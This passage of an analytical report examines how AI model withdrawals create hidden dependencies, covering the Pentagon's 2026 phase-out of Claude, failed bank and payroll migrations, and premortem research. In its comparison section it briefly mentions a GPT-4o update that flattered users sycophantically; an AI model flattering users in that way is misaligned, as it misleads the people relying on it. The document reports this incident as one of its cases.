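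Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office may hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model that poses a systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. This process is closer to the one Anthropic asked for in June, and it could end with a new filter instead of a withdrawal. The dialogue would also give customers some time to prepare if they heard about it, but it is optional, and Article 93 sets no notice period for customers.

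Officials will usually know even less than the provider about who relies on a model. They could ask the provider for a list of critical customers before they act, but in an emergency the provider can supply one only if the list already exists.

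## How the Pentagon removed Claude from its systems

In 2026, the US Department of Defense ordered its staff and contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within about six months, although Anthropic would have gone on supplying them. A customer that gives up a model in this way has two advantages over a provider planning a shutdown: it can search its own systems for the model, and it can keep the model running until a replacement works. Even so, the removal took about seven months, and more than four months after the order, an Air Force laboratory was still asking contractors to find out where they used Claude.

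The dispute was over terms of use. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* explains that Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted Claude for "all lawful purposes" and argued that existing rules already prohibited what Anthropic feared. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin found that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic by labelling it a supply-chain risk, according to a CNN report quoted in CDR Salamander's *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026). In a separate case on 25 September, an appeals court upheld the label by two votes to one, accepting the Pentagon's concern that a restricted model might shut down during an operation; Anthropic disagreed and said it might ask the full court to review the decision, according to Reuters' *US appeals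 court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

### From the order to the end of use

On 27 February, President Trump told all federal agencies to "immediately cease all use" of Anthropic's technology but gave them six months to end existing deployments, according to the law firm Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026). The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote on X that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon later limited the ban on contractors to work on defence contracts.

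Some suppliers acted before they had details. Within about a week, ten companies backed by the investor J2 Ventures had stopped or reduced their use of Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*.

In a memo of 6 March, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, gave military commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors, who then had until the end of the 180 days to certify full compliance (Alper, 2026, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*).

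The memo told officials to give priority to critical systems, such as those for nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence. That makes sense if the model is the main danger. If the bigger danger is breaking a system by removing the model, starting with less important systems is usually safer, because officials can learn from mistakes there.

The deadline then moved, as Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) found from internal memos:

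| Instruction | Date issued | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's post | 27 February | 27 August |
| Davies's first memo | 6 March | 2 September |
| Davies's second memo | 2 April | 29 September |
| Air Force Research Laboratory's memo to its contractors | 9 July | 1 August to report any use, 1 September to remove it |

The laboratory set an earlier deadline than the rest of the department to leave time for paperwork and contract changes. But its memo went out 98 days after Davies's second one, more than halfway through the 180 days. The Air Force had taken until 21 May to issue its own order, which was less than a page long. A contractor that first heard from the laboratory in July had 23 days to find every use of Claude and 54 days to remove it, slightly less than the 60 days' notice Anthropic gives before it retires a model. Some contractors had been notified earlier, and all of them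 could have learned about the ban from the news, but not what they would have to report.

On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also told Breitbart that the department had deleted "over 90%" of Anthropic's software from all its systems, according to Harici's *Pentagon to fully purge Anthropic AI from systems by end of September*. Neither report explains whether he was counting systems, users or the amount of work. If he was counting systems, the last tenth could easily have needed half of the effort.

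According to the Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, the BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products. The article says this took about two months longer than the original target of late August because Claude was in so many systems. The time from late August to 5 October is closer to five weeks, and the Pentagon missed its revised deadline of 29 September by a few days at most.

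### Four layers of dependency

The Pentagon used Claude in several ways, some much easier to undo than others. Early in the phase-out, Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* and a Reuters report in Air Force Times gave estimates of the work ahead. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) added an estimate from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. The outcomes in the last column come from Michael.

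| Layer | Early estimate | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Connection to the model | Minutes for the swap itself; more than a month before the change could begin for operations in Iran (Stanley) | No separate figure |
| Recertification for military networks | Months (an unnamed contractor); 12 to 18 months (Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security) | About 90% of classified work moved within six and a half months |
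| Palantir's Maven, which contained Claude | No duration, but parts of the software to rebuild (an unnamed source) | Finished "months" before 10 September |
| Staff habits | "Much longer" than the swap | No figure |

The swap could be quick because the military used Claude mainly to sift and summarise intelligence reports, and removing it left the underlying software in place. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that Claude sat on top of existing software, worked more like a chatbot than an independent agent, and could not launch a weapon. An unnamed source close to Palantir, the defence software company that hosted Claude on secure networks, called the swap simple.

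But the Pentagon needed an approved replacement first, and Claude had until recently been the only large language model publicly known to run on its classified networks. Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to supply those networks. More than three months later, the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

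Recertification means checking again that a changed system is safe to use on a military network. Kahn said even installing Microsoft Office inside the Pentagon takes many months. If Michael's figure is right, though, most of the work went much faster than Saunders expected. The department may have sped up its approvals, or it may have treated putting a new model in an approved product as a smaller change than adding a new system, the case Saunders was describing.

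Ending the use of Claude also doesn't prove that every replacement had passed its checks, because an office can remove Claude on time and work without a replacement. Some offices did this, at least for a while. One unnamed official told Reuters that staff were doing some of Claude's former tasks, such as searching large data sets, by hand in Microsoft Excel.

### Claude inside Maven

Palantir's Maven Smart System helps its military users analyze intelligence and choose targets for weapons. Claude ran inside this software. Two unnamed people told Reuters that Maven used many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. One expected Palantir to have to rebuild parts of the software as well as replace the model. Tursio had to do similar work, on a far smaller scale, when it moved its search tool to GPT-4.1.

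Michael's "months ago" is vague, but if it means at least two months, Palantir finished by about 10 July, less than four and a half months after the order. Some users may not have needed the replacement. A Marine Corps colonel said on 20 March that the Corps would not be using Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, 2026, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*), so the Corps either could do without Claude or had not yet come to rely on it.

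Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said on 11 October that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact, and now used models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Sankar had a reason to describe the change as painless, because he also said that the ability to switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth. His claim may be true of military operations without covering the analysts who work in Excel. Outsiders have little chance of checking it, since failures on classified networks rarely become public.

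### What staff had learned

Pentagon staff might keep looking for the old model's mistakes and miss the new one's. Kahn worried that this would make them trust wrong answers slightly more often at first. The risk is greatest for the most skilled users, who have built the most of their work around the old model.

Several of the people Reuters interviewed were unhappy about the change. A contractor said that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question, and developers complained that they would lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data. By September, however, Michael was saying that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and found Grok far faster than either. Both accounts are selective, because Reuters spoke to people who wanted to keep Claude and Michael was defending a decision he had helped to make. Nobody appears to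 have measured how long staff took to regain their old speed, or whether they made more mistakes in the meantime.

One official told DefenseScoop, which published Vincent's report, that they paid for Claude at home and got as much done there in 20 minutes as in four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of the Pentagon's AI platform, which did not let users build agents, so this is not a fair comparison of the models. It is also unclear whether the work at home was for the Pentagon. If it was, a search of the department's computers would not have found this use of Claude.

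### Asking suppliers to certify

The Pentagon could search its own networks but not inside every product it bought, so it asked contractors to certify that they had removed Anthropic's products from their defence work. Breaking Defense points out that software companies often subcontract or work as partners. A contractor can check the software it wrote, but for the rest it has to ask its suppliers, who may have to ask theirs.

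Small gaps in knowledge add up quickly along such a chain. Suppose a contractor uses software from 40 suppliers, and each has a 98% chance of knowing correctly whether its product contains Claude. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all 40 answers are right is:

0.98^40 = 0.45, or 45%

So a contractor could ask everyone, receive honest replies and still sign a false certificate more often than not.

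Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Reuters it was really hard for most vendors to certify that they had removed a company from their entire supply chain. His example was open-source code that came from Anthropic. Such code might well keep working after a contractor lost access to Claude, so it could make a certificate false even though it is not a dependency on the model. A contractor can also depend on Claude without having an Anthropic product to list, as when an analyst no longer remembers how to do a task without it.

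Certification therefore checks whether a supplier's products are present, which is what the Pentagon wanted to know if it regarded Anthropic as a security risk. If it were more worried about disruption, it would have to ask what would stop working, how badly, and how long repairs would take. The Air Force laboratory asked contractors to find and report their use of Anthropic's products a month before they had to remove them, which at least gave both sides a chance to discuss the consequences.

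A contractor also has reasons not to search thoroughly, because every use it reports means more work and possibly a change to its contract. But the partner at J2 Ventures said that most of the firm's companies interpreted the requirements very strictly because they had large defence contracts to protect. Such a company may remove uses of Claude that the ban did not cover, because removing them is easier than working out whether they count.

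### Exemptions for what turns up late

Davies's first memo allowed exemptions in "rare and extraordinary circumstances". A unit had to show that it needed Claude for a mission-critical activity that directly supported national security operations, and that it had no viable alternative. It also had to submit a plan for reducing the risk, and only Davies could approve it.

An exemption is useful when a unit discovers a dependency shortly before a deadline. A unit that finds Claude inside an important system in August can ask to keep it temporarily instead of breaking the system or hiding the problem. Headquarters also learns from the application about a use it may not have known of. Exemptions only work if the model remains available, so they would not have helped most customers when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone.

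The Pentagon's conditions for an exemption were too strict to cover many late discoveries. A payroll office that needed two more months to test a new model would have failed the first condition, since payroll does not directly support operations. A unit whose suitable replacement was still awaiting approval might have failed the last. Strict conditions stop people from using exemptions to avoid the order, but they also give a unit with a less important system little reason to report it.

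Turner expected a "flurry of waiver requests", but the press reports do not show how many units applied or succeeded. If use really had ended completely by early October, no exemption was still in effect. Davies's second memo had given everyone 27 more days. An extension like this helps units that have not yet found their dependencies, but it does not show headquarters where those dependencies are.

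### Unmapped, or known and slow to replace

A missed deadline is weak evidence that a dependency was unmapped. The Pentagon knew about its largest dependency before the order. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that an unnamed official conceded in mid-February that it would be difficult to replace Claude quickly, because other companies' models were behind in specialised government uses. Michael later said it was a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model". Palantir and the Pentagon also knew that Maven contained Claude. The work there was slow because people had to test, approve and rebuild things, and a perfect list of dependencies would not have shortened those steps much.

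Unmapped dependencies were more likely in the contractors' products. In July the laboratory asked its contractors to search all their systems, which it would hardly have done if it already had a complete list. But the request doesn't show how many unknown uses there were, and the published accounts include no case of a military system failing because nobody knew it contained Claude. The agents and workflows that staff had built for themselves were probably partly mapped. Managers knew that staff were using Claude, but few can have known everything they had made with it.

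Part of the delay was deliberate. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build new workflows, so the number of dependencies may have grown after the order. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, hoping that the government and Anthropic would settle. This plan was reasonable, since Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on the day Hegseth's original six months ran out. Programmers using Gemini 2.0 Flash had also shown no sign of hurrying when Google moved its shutdown date.

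Michael's remedy was to use several models. This should make the next replacement faster, because another approved model will already be on the network. It will do less to reveal unmapped dependencies and could add to them. Sankar said that people who build AI applications choose their own models, so each application may rely on a different one. The Pentagon would then have to find out which model each application used before removing any.

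## What failed IT migrations show about unseen dependencies

The Pentagon knew about its largest dependencies on Claude before it ordered the removal, but outsiders cannot check how many others it missed. Failed IT migrations are easier to study because regulators and auditors can often read the internal papers and establish who knew what before a bank or government changed computer systems.

According to the records of failed migrations at one British bank and two public payrolls, staff or contractors had noticed many of the problems before launch, and in some cases the people in charge knew about them too. These records only partly support the common explanation that old systems contain dependencies nobody knows about until the system is gone.

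### TSB's plan

TSB, a retail bank with about 5.2 million customers, separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds' computer systems, which its contract allowed until 2024. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and expected to save about £160 million a year by moving TSB to a UK version of Proteo, the platform to which Sabadell had already moved seven other banks. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) describes in detail what followed and explains why the Authority, one of TSB's two regulators, fined the bank.

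TSB did look for dependencies. Its staff found 115 differences between Spanish and UK banking that Proteo would have to cover, and 296 gaps between Proteo and TSB's own needs, 46 of them critical. They then began about 150 "dossiers", each describing one part of how the bank worked and requiring a senior executive's sign-off. The dossiers were due by December 2015, but staff were still writing them in March 2016, when the board approved the overall plan. TSB therefore scheduled the building work before it had a full list of what it needed. A year later, testing fell behind partly because the plan had not accounted for detailed dependencies on design decisions.

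The planners had worked backwards from a deadline at the end of 2017. By September, TSB was clearly going to miss it. Nine days after the board asked for a new plan, and before anyone had finished one, TSB announced that it would migrate in the first quarter of 2018.

An outside consultancy had just used five months of results to forecast that the full set of user tests would last until May 2018 and a reduced set until the end of February. TSB's new plan assumed that staff would finish nearly all of a set slightly larger than the reduced one by the end of December, but they finished in April.

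The new plan also contained 15 guiding principles, and TSB departed from three of them to save time. It ran more kinds of testing in parallel than it had intended, began dress rehearsals without first completing a clean trial of the data transfer, and skipped a separate phase of regression testing. About two weeks before the launch, executives asked the bank's risk team to wrap up its oversight so that other staff could concentrate on getting ready.

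TSB moved some services early, including cash machines and the mobile app, but planned to transfer nearly all customer data in one weekend. It thought moving customers in stages would be difficult and expensive, and that Lloyds would resist. A staged move could also have stopped customers from seeing all their accounts in one place.

Slaughter and May, the law firm TSB commissioned to investigate the failure, agreed that migrating in a single move is the fastest, cheapest and simplest approach. But Computer Weekly's *TSB programme pulled apart in report on IT meltdown* reports that the firm found the board had not been shown a full range of alternatives. The choice mattered more because TSB had no practical way to return to Lloyds' systems afterwards.

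### The test that TSB left out

TSB intended its two new data centres to serve customers at the same time, so that one could take over if the other failed. A load balancer, a device that distributes requests, would send each customer to one centre and keep them there.

On 28 February 2018, TSB decided to test its digital banking under heavy load with both data centres running. SABIS, the Sabadell subsidiary that was building the platform, then proposed using only one, because the full test would have taken cash machines out of service for three to four hours. TSB staff agreed informally and did not record the decision or report it to a senior committee.

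Before launch, TSB's migration team tested the new platform in only one of its two data centres, reasoning that if it coped on half its capacity, it should cope on all of it. This was true of capacity, but the test could not reveal faults in how the two centres worked together. After launch, the platform sometimes sent a logged-in customer's next request to the other centre, which had no record of the login, so the customer was told the session had expired. TSB (2019) blamed much of the disruption on differences between the centres, which were supposed to be identical. The Financial Conduct Authority concluded that the original test, which covered both centres, would probably have found the problem.

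The people who approved the launch had little chance of noticing the omission. A 65-page test report mentioned that staff had used only one centre, but treated this as a reason to expect better performance in real use. The two-page summary did not explicitly mention it, according to the *Final Notice* (2022) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, TSB's other regulator. TSB circulated the summary at 5:19 pm on the day before the board met to decide. Scottish Financial Review's *TSB and parent Sabadell mauled by IT crash report* (2019) quotes TSB's former chief executive, who said that, if the findings were right, the decision to test only one centre "was kept from me and the rest of the TSB board."

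TSB also lacked documents that might have helped. In August 2017 its internal auditors warned that the IT department had no complete, verified design of the new infrastructure. TSB agreed to accept instead a database of what SABIS had built, but in February 2018 stopped asking for proof that the database was accurate. Senior IT staff thought the auditors had closed the matter too early. One wrote in an email, "I'll stay quiet with audit", and planned to keep pressing for the information.

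### A supplier's assurances

SABIS relied on 85 other suppliers and had never managed a large number of UK subcontractors. TSB did not formally assess at the outset whether SABIS could do the job. Computer Weekly's *TSB neglected to assess capabilities of main IT provider* reports that TSB did not examine SABIS as it would have an outside firm, because both companies belonged to the same group.

Less than three weeks before the launch, TSB asked SABIS for reassurance that the platform would perform as agreed. SABIS replied on 5 April that it felt "comfortable" about the remaining tests, and that three of its four critical suppliers had confirmed they were ready. The fourth confirmed five days later. All but one of these statements came with a list of unfinished tasks or tests, and some expressed an expectation rather than a fact. TSB did not ask for updated versions before it decided to launch.

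The board's papers did not include SABIS's letter. The IT department stated in one paragraph that SABIS was ready and that the board could rely on its confirmation. The readiness memo ran to 972 pages, but on this point the board was relying on an assurance that was itself based on other companies' promises. The Pentagon's contractors faced a similar problem when they had to certify that their suppliers had removed Claude.

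### What happened to TSB's customers

TSB switched to the new platform on Sunday 22 April 2018. The data arrived intact, but TSB took internet banking down at 7 pm, about an hour after it went live. Around 40 customers had reported seeing someone else's finances, usually a relative's. The platform had given online access to people who held a power of attorney or similar role and could normally see the other person's account only in a branch. This affected 440 customers. TSB had records of all of them, but the new platform did not reflect how they used their accounts.

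On Monday only about 10% of attempts to log in to internet banking succeeded, and 48% of mobile app payments failed. Many customers phoned instead. TSB had planned for up to 50% more calls than usual, but an error in the phone system left it with about a quarter of the line capacity it expected. Callers who reached the automated menu waited about 90 minutes, and 70% of them gave up. Other customers went to branches, where the new software was crashing.

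TSB's phone lines and branches were supposed to be a fallback for its app. They failed partly because TSB had moved them to the new platform the same weekend as the app, and partly because so many people needed them at once.

TSB had also overlooked some customers' circumstances. Many business customers could not pay anyone new because they had not yet set up a new security app. The bank's systems recorded only some categories of vulnerable customer, so staff struggled to identify the people who most needed help.

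TSB's executives had rehearsed a similar crisis a month earlier. The exercise combined a ransomware attack with failures in the app, phones and branches. However, it assumed that repairs would take a few days, and SABIS did not take part. TSB later said it had not planned for a crisis on this scale because it would not have launched if it had thought one plausible. Premortems, in which planners start by assuming that the project has failed, are meant to prevent this kind of reasoning.

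TSB did not return to normal until 10 December. It received 225,492 complaints and paid £32.7 million in redress. Fraud attempts peaked at 70 times their usual level, according to Slaughter and May. *TSB board "lacked common sense" before IT meltdown* (Lunn, 2019) put the total cost at £330 million, including fraud losses.

In December 2022 the Financial Conduct Authority fined TSB £29.75 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £18.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA later fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 over his supervision of the outsourcing, according to FX News Group's *UK regulator fines former Chief Information Officer of TSB Bank*.

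TSB's board disputed parts of Slaughter and May's report, citing nine successful rehearsals and early transfers and a pilot with more than 1,600 employees. But the employees had too few accounts to put the platform under realistic load, and executives had already reported in October 2017 that testing had missed some faults in the services transferred early and that recovery had been too slow.

### Canada's Phoenix payroll

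In 2009 Canada's federal government began replacing the 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies. It hired IBM to help build the replacement, Phoenix. In 2012 IBM estimated the cost at $274 million, but the approved budget was $155 million. The executives in charge reduced the work to fit the budget rather than ask for more money.

*Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, 2018) found that Phoenix executives had removed or postponed more than 100 important functions. One was processing requests for retroactive pay, which employees needed when, for example, they had temporarily done a superior's job. The executives planned to add these functions after every department had moved to Phoenix.

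The auditors also checked 111 of the 984 functions that the government had said it needed at launch. Thirty were missing. About 16 others had failed their tests, and nobody had retested them. Together, these made up roughly 41% of the sample, which would be about 400 of the 984 functions if the sample was typical.

Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department in charge, did not fully consult other departments about what they needed. The government was also eliminating about 1,200 pay adviser positions and creating 550 positions, mostly for advisers, at a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. The previous advisers had corrected errors and answered colleagues' questions, and probably knew things about their own departments' pay that nobody had written into a specification.

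The department had planned a pilot, but the executives cancelled it in June 2015 because Phoenix had serious defects and they had no time to reschedule. They launched Phoenix in two waves, in February and April 2016, after cutting the gap between them from seven months to two. This left little time to learn from the first 34 departments before moving the other 67.

Staff at the Miramichi centre and in the departments had raised concerns that the project's leaders did not heed or did not understand well, according to Federal Retirees' *Auditor General Report on Phoenix Pay System an “incomprehensible failure”* (2018). IT Business' *Auditor general calls Phoenix pay system rollout an ‘incomprehensible failure’* reports that the deputy minister in charge received no independent information that the system was unready.

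About 30% of employees had a pay error in early April 2016, and 51% did a year later. By June 2017, uncorrected overpayments and underpayments totaled more than $520 million.

The government is replacing Phoenix with Dayforce, at an estimated cost of more than $4.2 billion. HR Reporter's *From Phoenix to Dayforce* reports that the Miramichi centre still had a backlog of over 233,000 pay transactions in September 2025. In January 2026 the government cut about three years from the schedule for moving departments to Dayforce, partly to avoid the cost of running two systems at once. The current auditor general has warned the government about the risks of hurrying.

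### Queensland Health's payroll

In March 2010, Queensland Health, which runs the Australian state's public hospitals and then employed about 78,000 people, switched to a new payroll system. Many employees were then paid the wrong amount or nothing at all. The Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry reported in 2013 that the payroll failure might be the worst failure of public administration in Australia. The expected cost, including years of repairs and extra payroll staff, was about A$1.2 billion.

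Hospital pay is complicated because people work nights, swap shifts and earn many different allowances. Payroll staff knew a good deal about the pay rules, but the state and its contractor, IBM, set the project's scope in a hurry and never agreed on a complete description of what the system had to do. So when testers found a wrong result, the two sides could argue about whether it was a defect or a new requirement.

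The user testing manager, from an outside firm, warned that the system was not ready. The project's board went ahead despite known defects, which it planned to work around. Chesterman blamed "unwarranted urgency" and a lack of diligence by state officials. The urgency came largely from fear that the old payroll system, which its supplier no longer supported, would fail before it was replaced.

### How often IT projects go badly wrong

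These three cases are famous because they went so badly, so they cannot show how common such failures are. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think*, compared planned and actual costs for 1,471 IT projects, most of them in public agencies. The average project cost 27% more than planned. But one in six was an extreme case, and these ran 200% over budget on average and took almost 70% longer than planned. The average for the other five-sixths must therefore have been slightly under budget:

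(27% − 200% ÷ 6) ÷ (5 ÷ 6) = −7.6%

So the average overrun describes hardly any actual project. Most did reasonably well, and a minority were disasters.

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) examined 5,392 projects in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* and found that large overruns follow a power law. This means that:

chance of an overrun larger than x = C × x^−α

C and α are constants estimated from the data. If α were 1.5, for example, an overrun above 400% would be about a third as likely as one above 200% (2^−1.5 = 0.35). Under a bell curve, extreme results become rare much faster. Exceeding the average by four standard deviations is about 700 times less likely than exceeding it by two. A manager who assumes a bell curve will badly underestimate the chance of a very large overrun.

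Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner give more recent figures in their book *How Big Things Get Done* (2023). The average IT project in Flyvbjerg's database ran 73% over budget. Eighteen per cent of projects ran at least 50% over, and the average overrun among these was 447%.

The 2022 paper suggests that dependencies cause the extreme cases. In a computer simulation, a problem in one component spread to the components connected to it, producing a few enormous overruns among many small ones. The simulation shows that dependencies could produce the observed pattern, but it doesn't rule out other possible causes, such as budgets set too low to win approval or customers who kept changing their minds. The data also don't record whether anyone knew about a dependency before it caused trouble.

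Data on cost overruns can leave out broken dependencies entirely. Phoenix's executives stayed within budget by removing functions that employees needed, so a database that compared planned and actual spending at launch might have listed the project as a success. Most of the harm to TSB's customers also came after launch.

### Who knew about the problems

The problems in these three projects fall into three groups. Some were unknown to everyone, as far as investigators could tell. Others were unreported, meaning that someone knew about them but the people deciding on the launch did not. The rest were overridden, meaning that the decision-makers knew about them and launched anyway.

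| Case | Unknown | Unreported | Overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSB | Faulty set-up of the data centres; online access for people with powers of attorney | The decision to test only one centre; the caveats in suppliers' confirmations | Late and overlapping tests; no separate regression phase; no way back |
| Phoenix | Some weaknesses that departments found only in use | Much of what the pay centre and departments knew | More than 100 missing functions; the cancelled pilot; known security risks |
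| Queensland Health | Probably some combinations of pay rules | Rules that payroll staff knew but the project had not written down | The test manager's warning; known defects |

This grouping is a judgement that depends on who counts as a decision-maker. TSB's executives knew how far behind the testing was, so for them the problem counts as overridden. The plan they gave the board did not clearly explain the delays, so for some board members the problem may have been partly unreported.

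Better discovery methods are needed only for unknown problems. Unreported problems require a way for testers, payroll staff and suppliers to tell decision-makers what they know. Preventing known problems from being overridden requires someone with the authority to delay a launch, and a deadline that can move. Phoenix's executives had removed the missing functions themselves, so another inventory would not have helped them.

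Phoenix and Queensland Health failed mainly because problems went unreported or warnings were overridden. TSB is the best evidence for the common explanation, because a fault that apparently nobody knew about caused much of the trouble with its app and website. TSB had already planned a test suitable for finding the fault, so it didn't need a new method, but it dropped the test to spare customers a few hours without cash machines.

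Inquiries probably make unknown problems look rarer than they are. Investigators look for people who should have acted, and with hindsight they can find a warning of almost any problem. Successful projects must also have had nervous testers and late reports, but nobody commissions inquiries into them. Investigators can also miss evidence. According to Tech Monitor, Slaughter and May complained of obstacles when it tried to analyse the new platform's defects, so it is hard to tell how many faults staff had recorded before the launch.

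### How far the comparison with AI models goes

Some failures involving AI models fall into the same groups. OpenAI overrode a warning when it launched the sycophantic update to GPT-4o despite some expert testers' unease. Users' attachment to GPT-4o itself was closer to an unknown dependency, and its strength surprised the company in August 2025.

Model changes can also be as abrupt as TSB's weekend migration. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o for ordinary ChatGPT users in a single day. IBM, which TSB brought in to help with repairs, described another bank's migration that opened first to the project team, then to staff and then to selected customers. Model providers can stage rollouts the same way.

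Customers' fallback models could also become overloaded, as TSB's phone lines did. If a provider suddenly withdraws a popular model, thousands of applications may switch to the same replacement within minutes. A fallback that worked when one company tested it could then be too slow or unavailable.

Unlike TSB, a model provider can often bring the old model back, which gives it time to find dependencies that nobody noticed before the switch. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o, whereas TSB had to repair its new platform while customers were using it.

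In other ways a model provider is worse off than TSB, which could write to every customer and controlled the whole migration, so its board could have stopped it. A model provider cannot list all its users, and each customer carries out its own migration. Even if the provider checks its side perfectly, it cannot tell whether a hospital's supplier has tested the replacement.

The largest difference is that a bank or payroll system has a specification, however incomplete. A payment must reach the right account, and the law and the employment contract determine what a nurse should earn. TSB could write more than 39,000 tests because its staff could say what each result should be. No one has a list of everything people use a model for, and many users could not describe what they rely on. Tursio, for example, discovered what its prompts had left out only when it changed models. Unknown dependencies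 are therefore probably a larger share of the problem for AI models than they were in these three migrations.

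## How premortems are run and what the experiments found

A premortem is a planning exercise in which a team assumes that its plan has failed and writes down the reasons. A provider could hold one in an afternoon before each launch or retirement, without access to its customers' systems. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, recommended the method because too many people keep their doubts to themselves during planning. Unspoken doubts were a large part of the trouble at TSB and in the two payroll projects.

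People can stay quiet even when little is at stake. McDermott (2023), writing for the US research organisation MITRE, recalls a class on premortems that Klein taught in 2022. Klein gave the audience time to read the agenda and then asked for questions or comments. Nobody offered any, although McDermott had noticed some oddities in the order of events.

### The procedure

Klein's version has five steps:

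1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For several minutes, everyone silently writes down every reason they can think of, especially reasons they would normally think it impolitic to mention.
4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and they keep going round until they have recorded them all.
5. After the session, the project manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

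In a premortem, the leader asks the team to assume the plan has failed and explain why. Someone who gives an awkward reason is then doing the exercise well, whereas in an ordinary review, anyone who says what might go wrong can seem disloyal to the plan.

Staff at the Savannah River Site, a US nuclear facility, tried the method shortly after Klein's article came out and have used it ever since. *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), published by the Energy Facility Contractors Group (EFCOG), which represents companies that run sites for the US Department of Energy, describes their procedure in more detail. The facilitator describes a vivid failure in which the project is far over budget, people are suing, and team members avoid eye contact when they pass each other in the street. The team then writes down risks in silence. This can last 20 minutes and ends when fewer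 than a fifth of the team are still writing. Each person then gives only one risk per turn, because the first speaker might otherwise name all the risks that others had written down.

The Savannah River procedure also has the whole team work out a response to each risk, a task Klein leaves to the project manager. If time is short, each member can put sticky notes on the three risks that worry them most. A session takes about three hours on average.

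Klein gives an example from a military project to supply software for planning air campaigns. One team member, who had been silent through a long kickoff meeting, wrote that an algorithm would not easily fit on some of the laptops used in the field and would take hours to run. The algorithm's developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. In another organisation, a senior executive pointed out that the team would not have time to prepare a business case before an upcoming corporate review. Nobody had brought up time limits in the 90-minute kickoff meeting.

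In both cases, somebody in the room already had the information. Both are success stories chosen by the method's best-known advocate, so they show what a premortem can do but not how often it does so.

### The 30% figure

Klein supported the method with an experiment on prospective hindsight, which means imagining that an event has already happened. Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published the experiment in 1989. According to Klein, they found that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%."

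Collins explains in *The premortem* that, in an experiment, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, including whether they were correct.

Suppose an engineer would normally list ten ways a model retirement could go wrong, four of which are real problems. In a premortem, the same engineer might list thirteen. The three extra items could all be real problems or all be false alarms, and someone would have to check them either way.

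The figure measures a difference in how many reasons people wrote down, but other writers who repeat it have sometimes made a larger claim. EFCOG writes that the method increases the ability to identify risks by up to 30%. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a paper about helping a clinic's patients stop smoking, describes the gain as greater accuracy in identifying future outcomes.

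### Effects on confidence

Several later experiments measured how confident people felt about a plan. In 2010 Veinott, Klein and Wiggins asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak, and compared five ways of doing so. Collins reports that the premortem lowered confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. Confidence recovered after the students had thought of solutions, most of all in the premortem group.

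In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott tested a more familiar plan: students had five days to change their email password after a possible security breach. Among 53 students, those who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence in it than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. They also seemed to feel they understood the plan less well, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.077). A second experiment with 43 students found no clear difference between doing the exercise alone and in a group. This is mildly encouraging for a provider whose customers cannot all attend a meeting, but the sample was small and the students rated only their confidence and understanding, not the risks they had thought of.

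Lowering confidence helps only people who are overconfident, and these experiments had no real outcome that could show whether the students were. Confidence is also fairly easy to lower. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports that two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence among national security officials. A three-hour premortem therefore has to reveal real risks to be worth the time.

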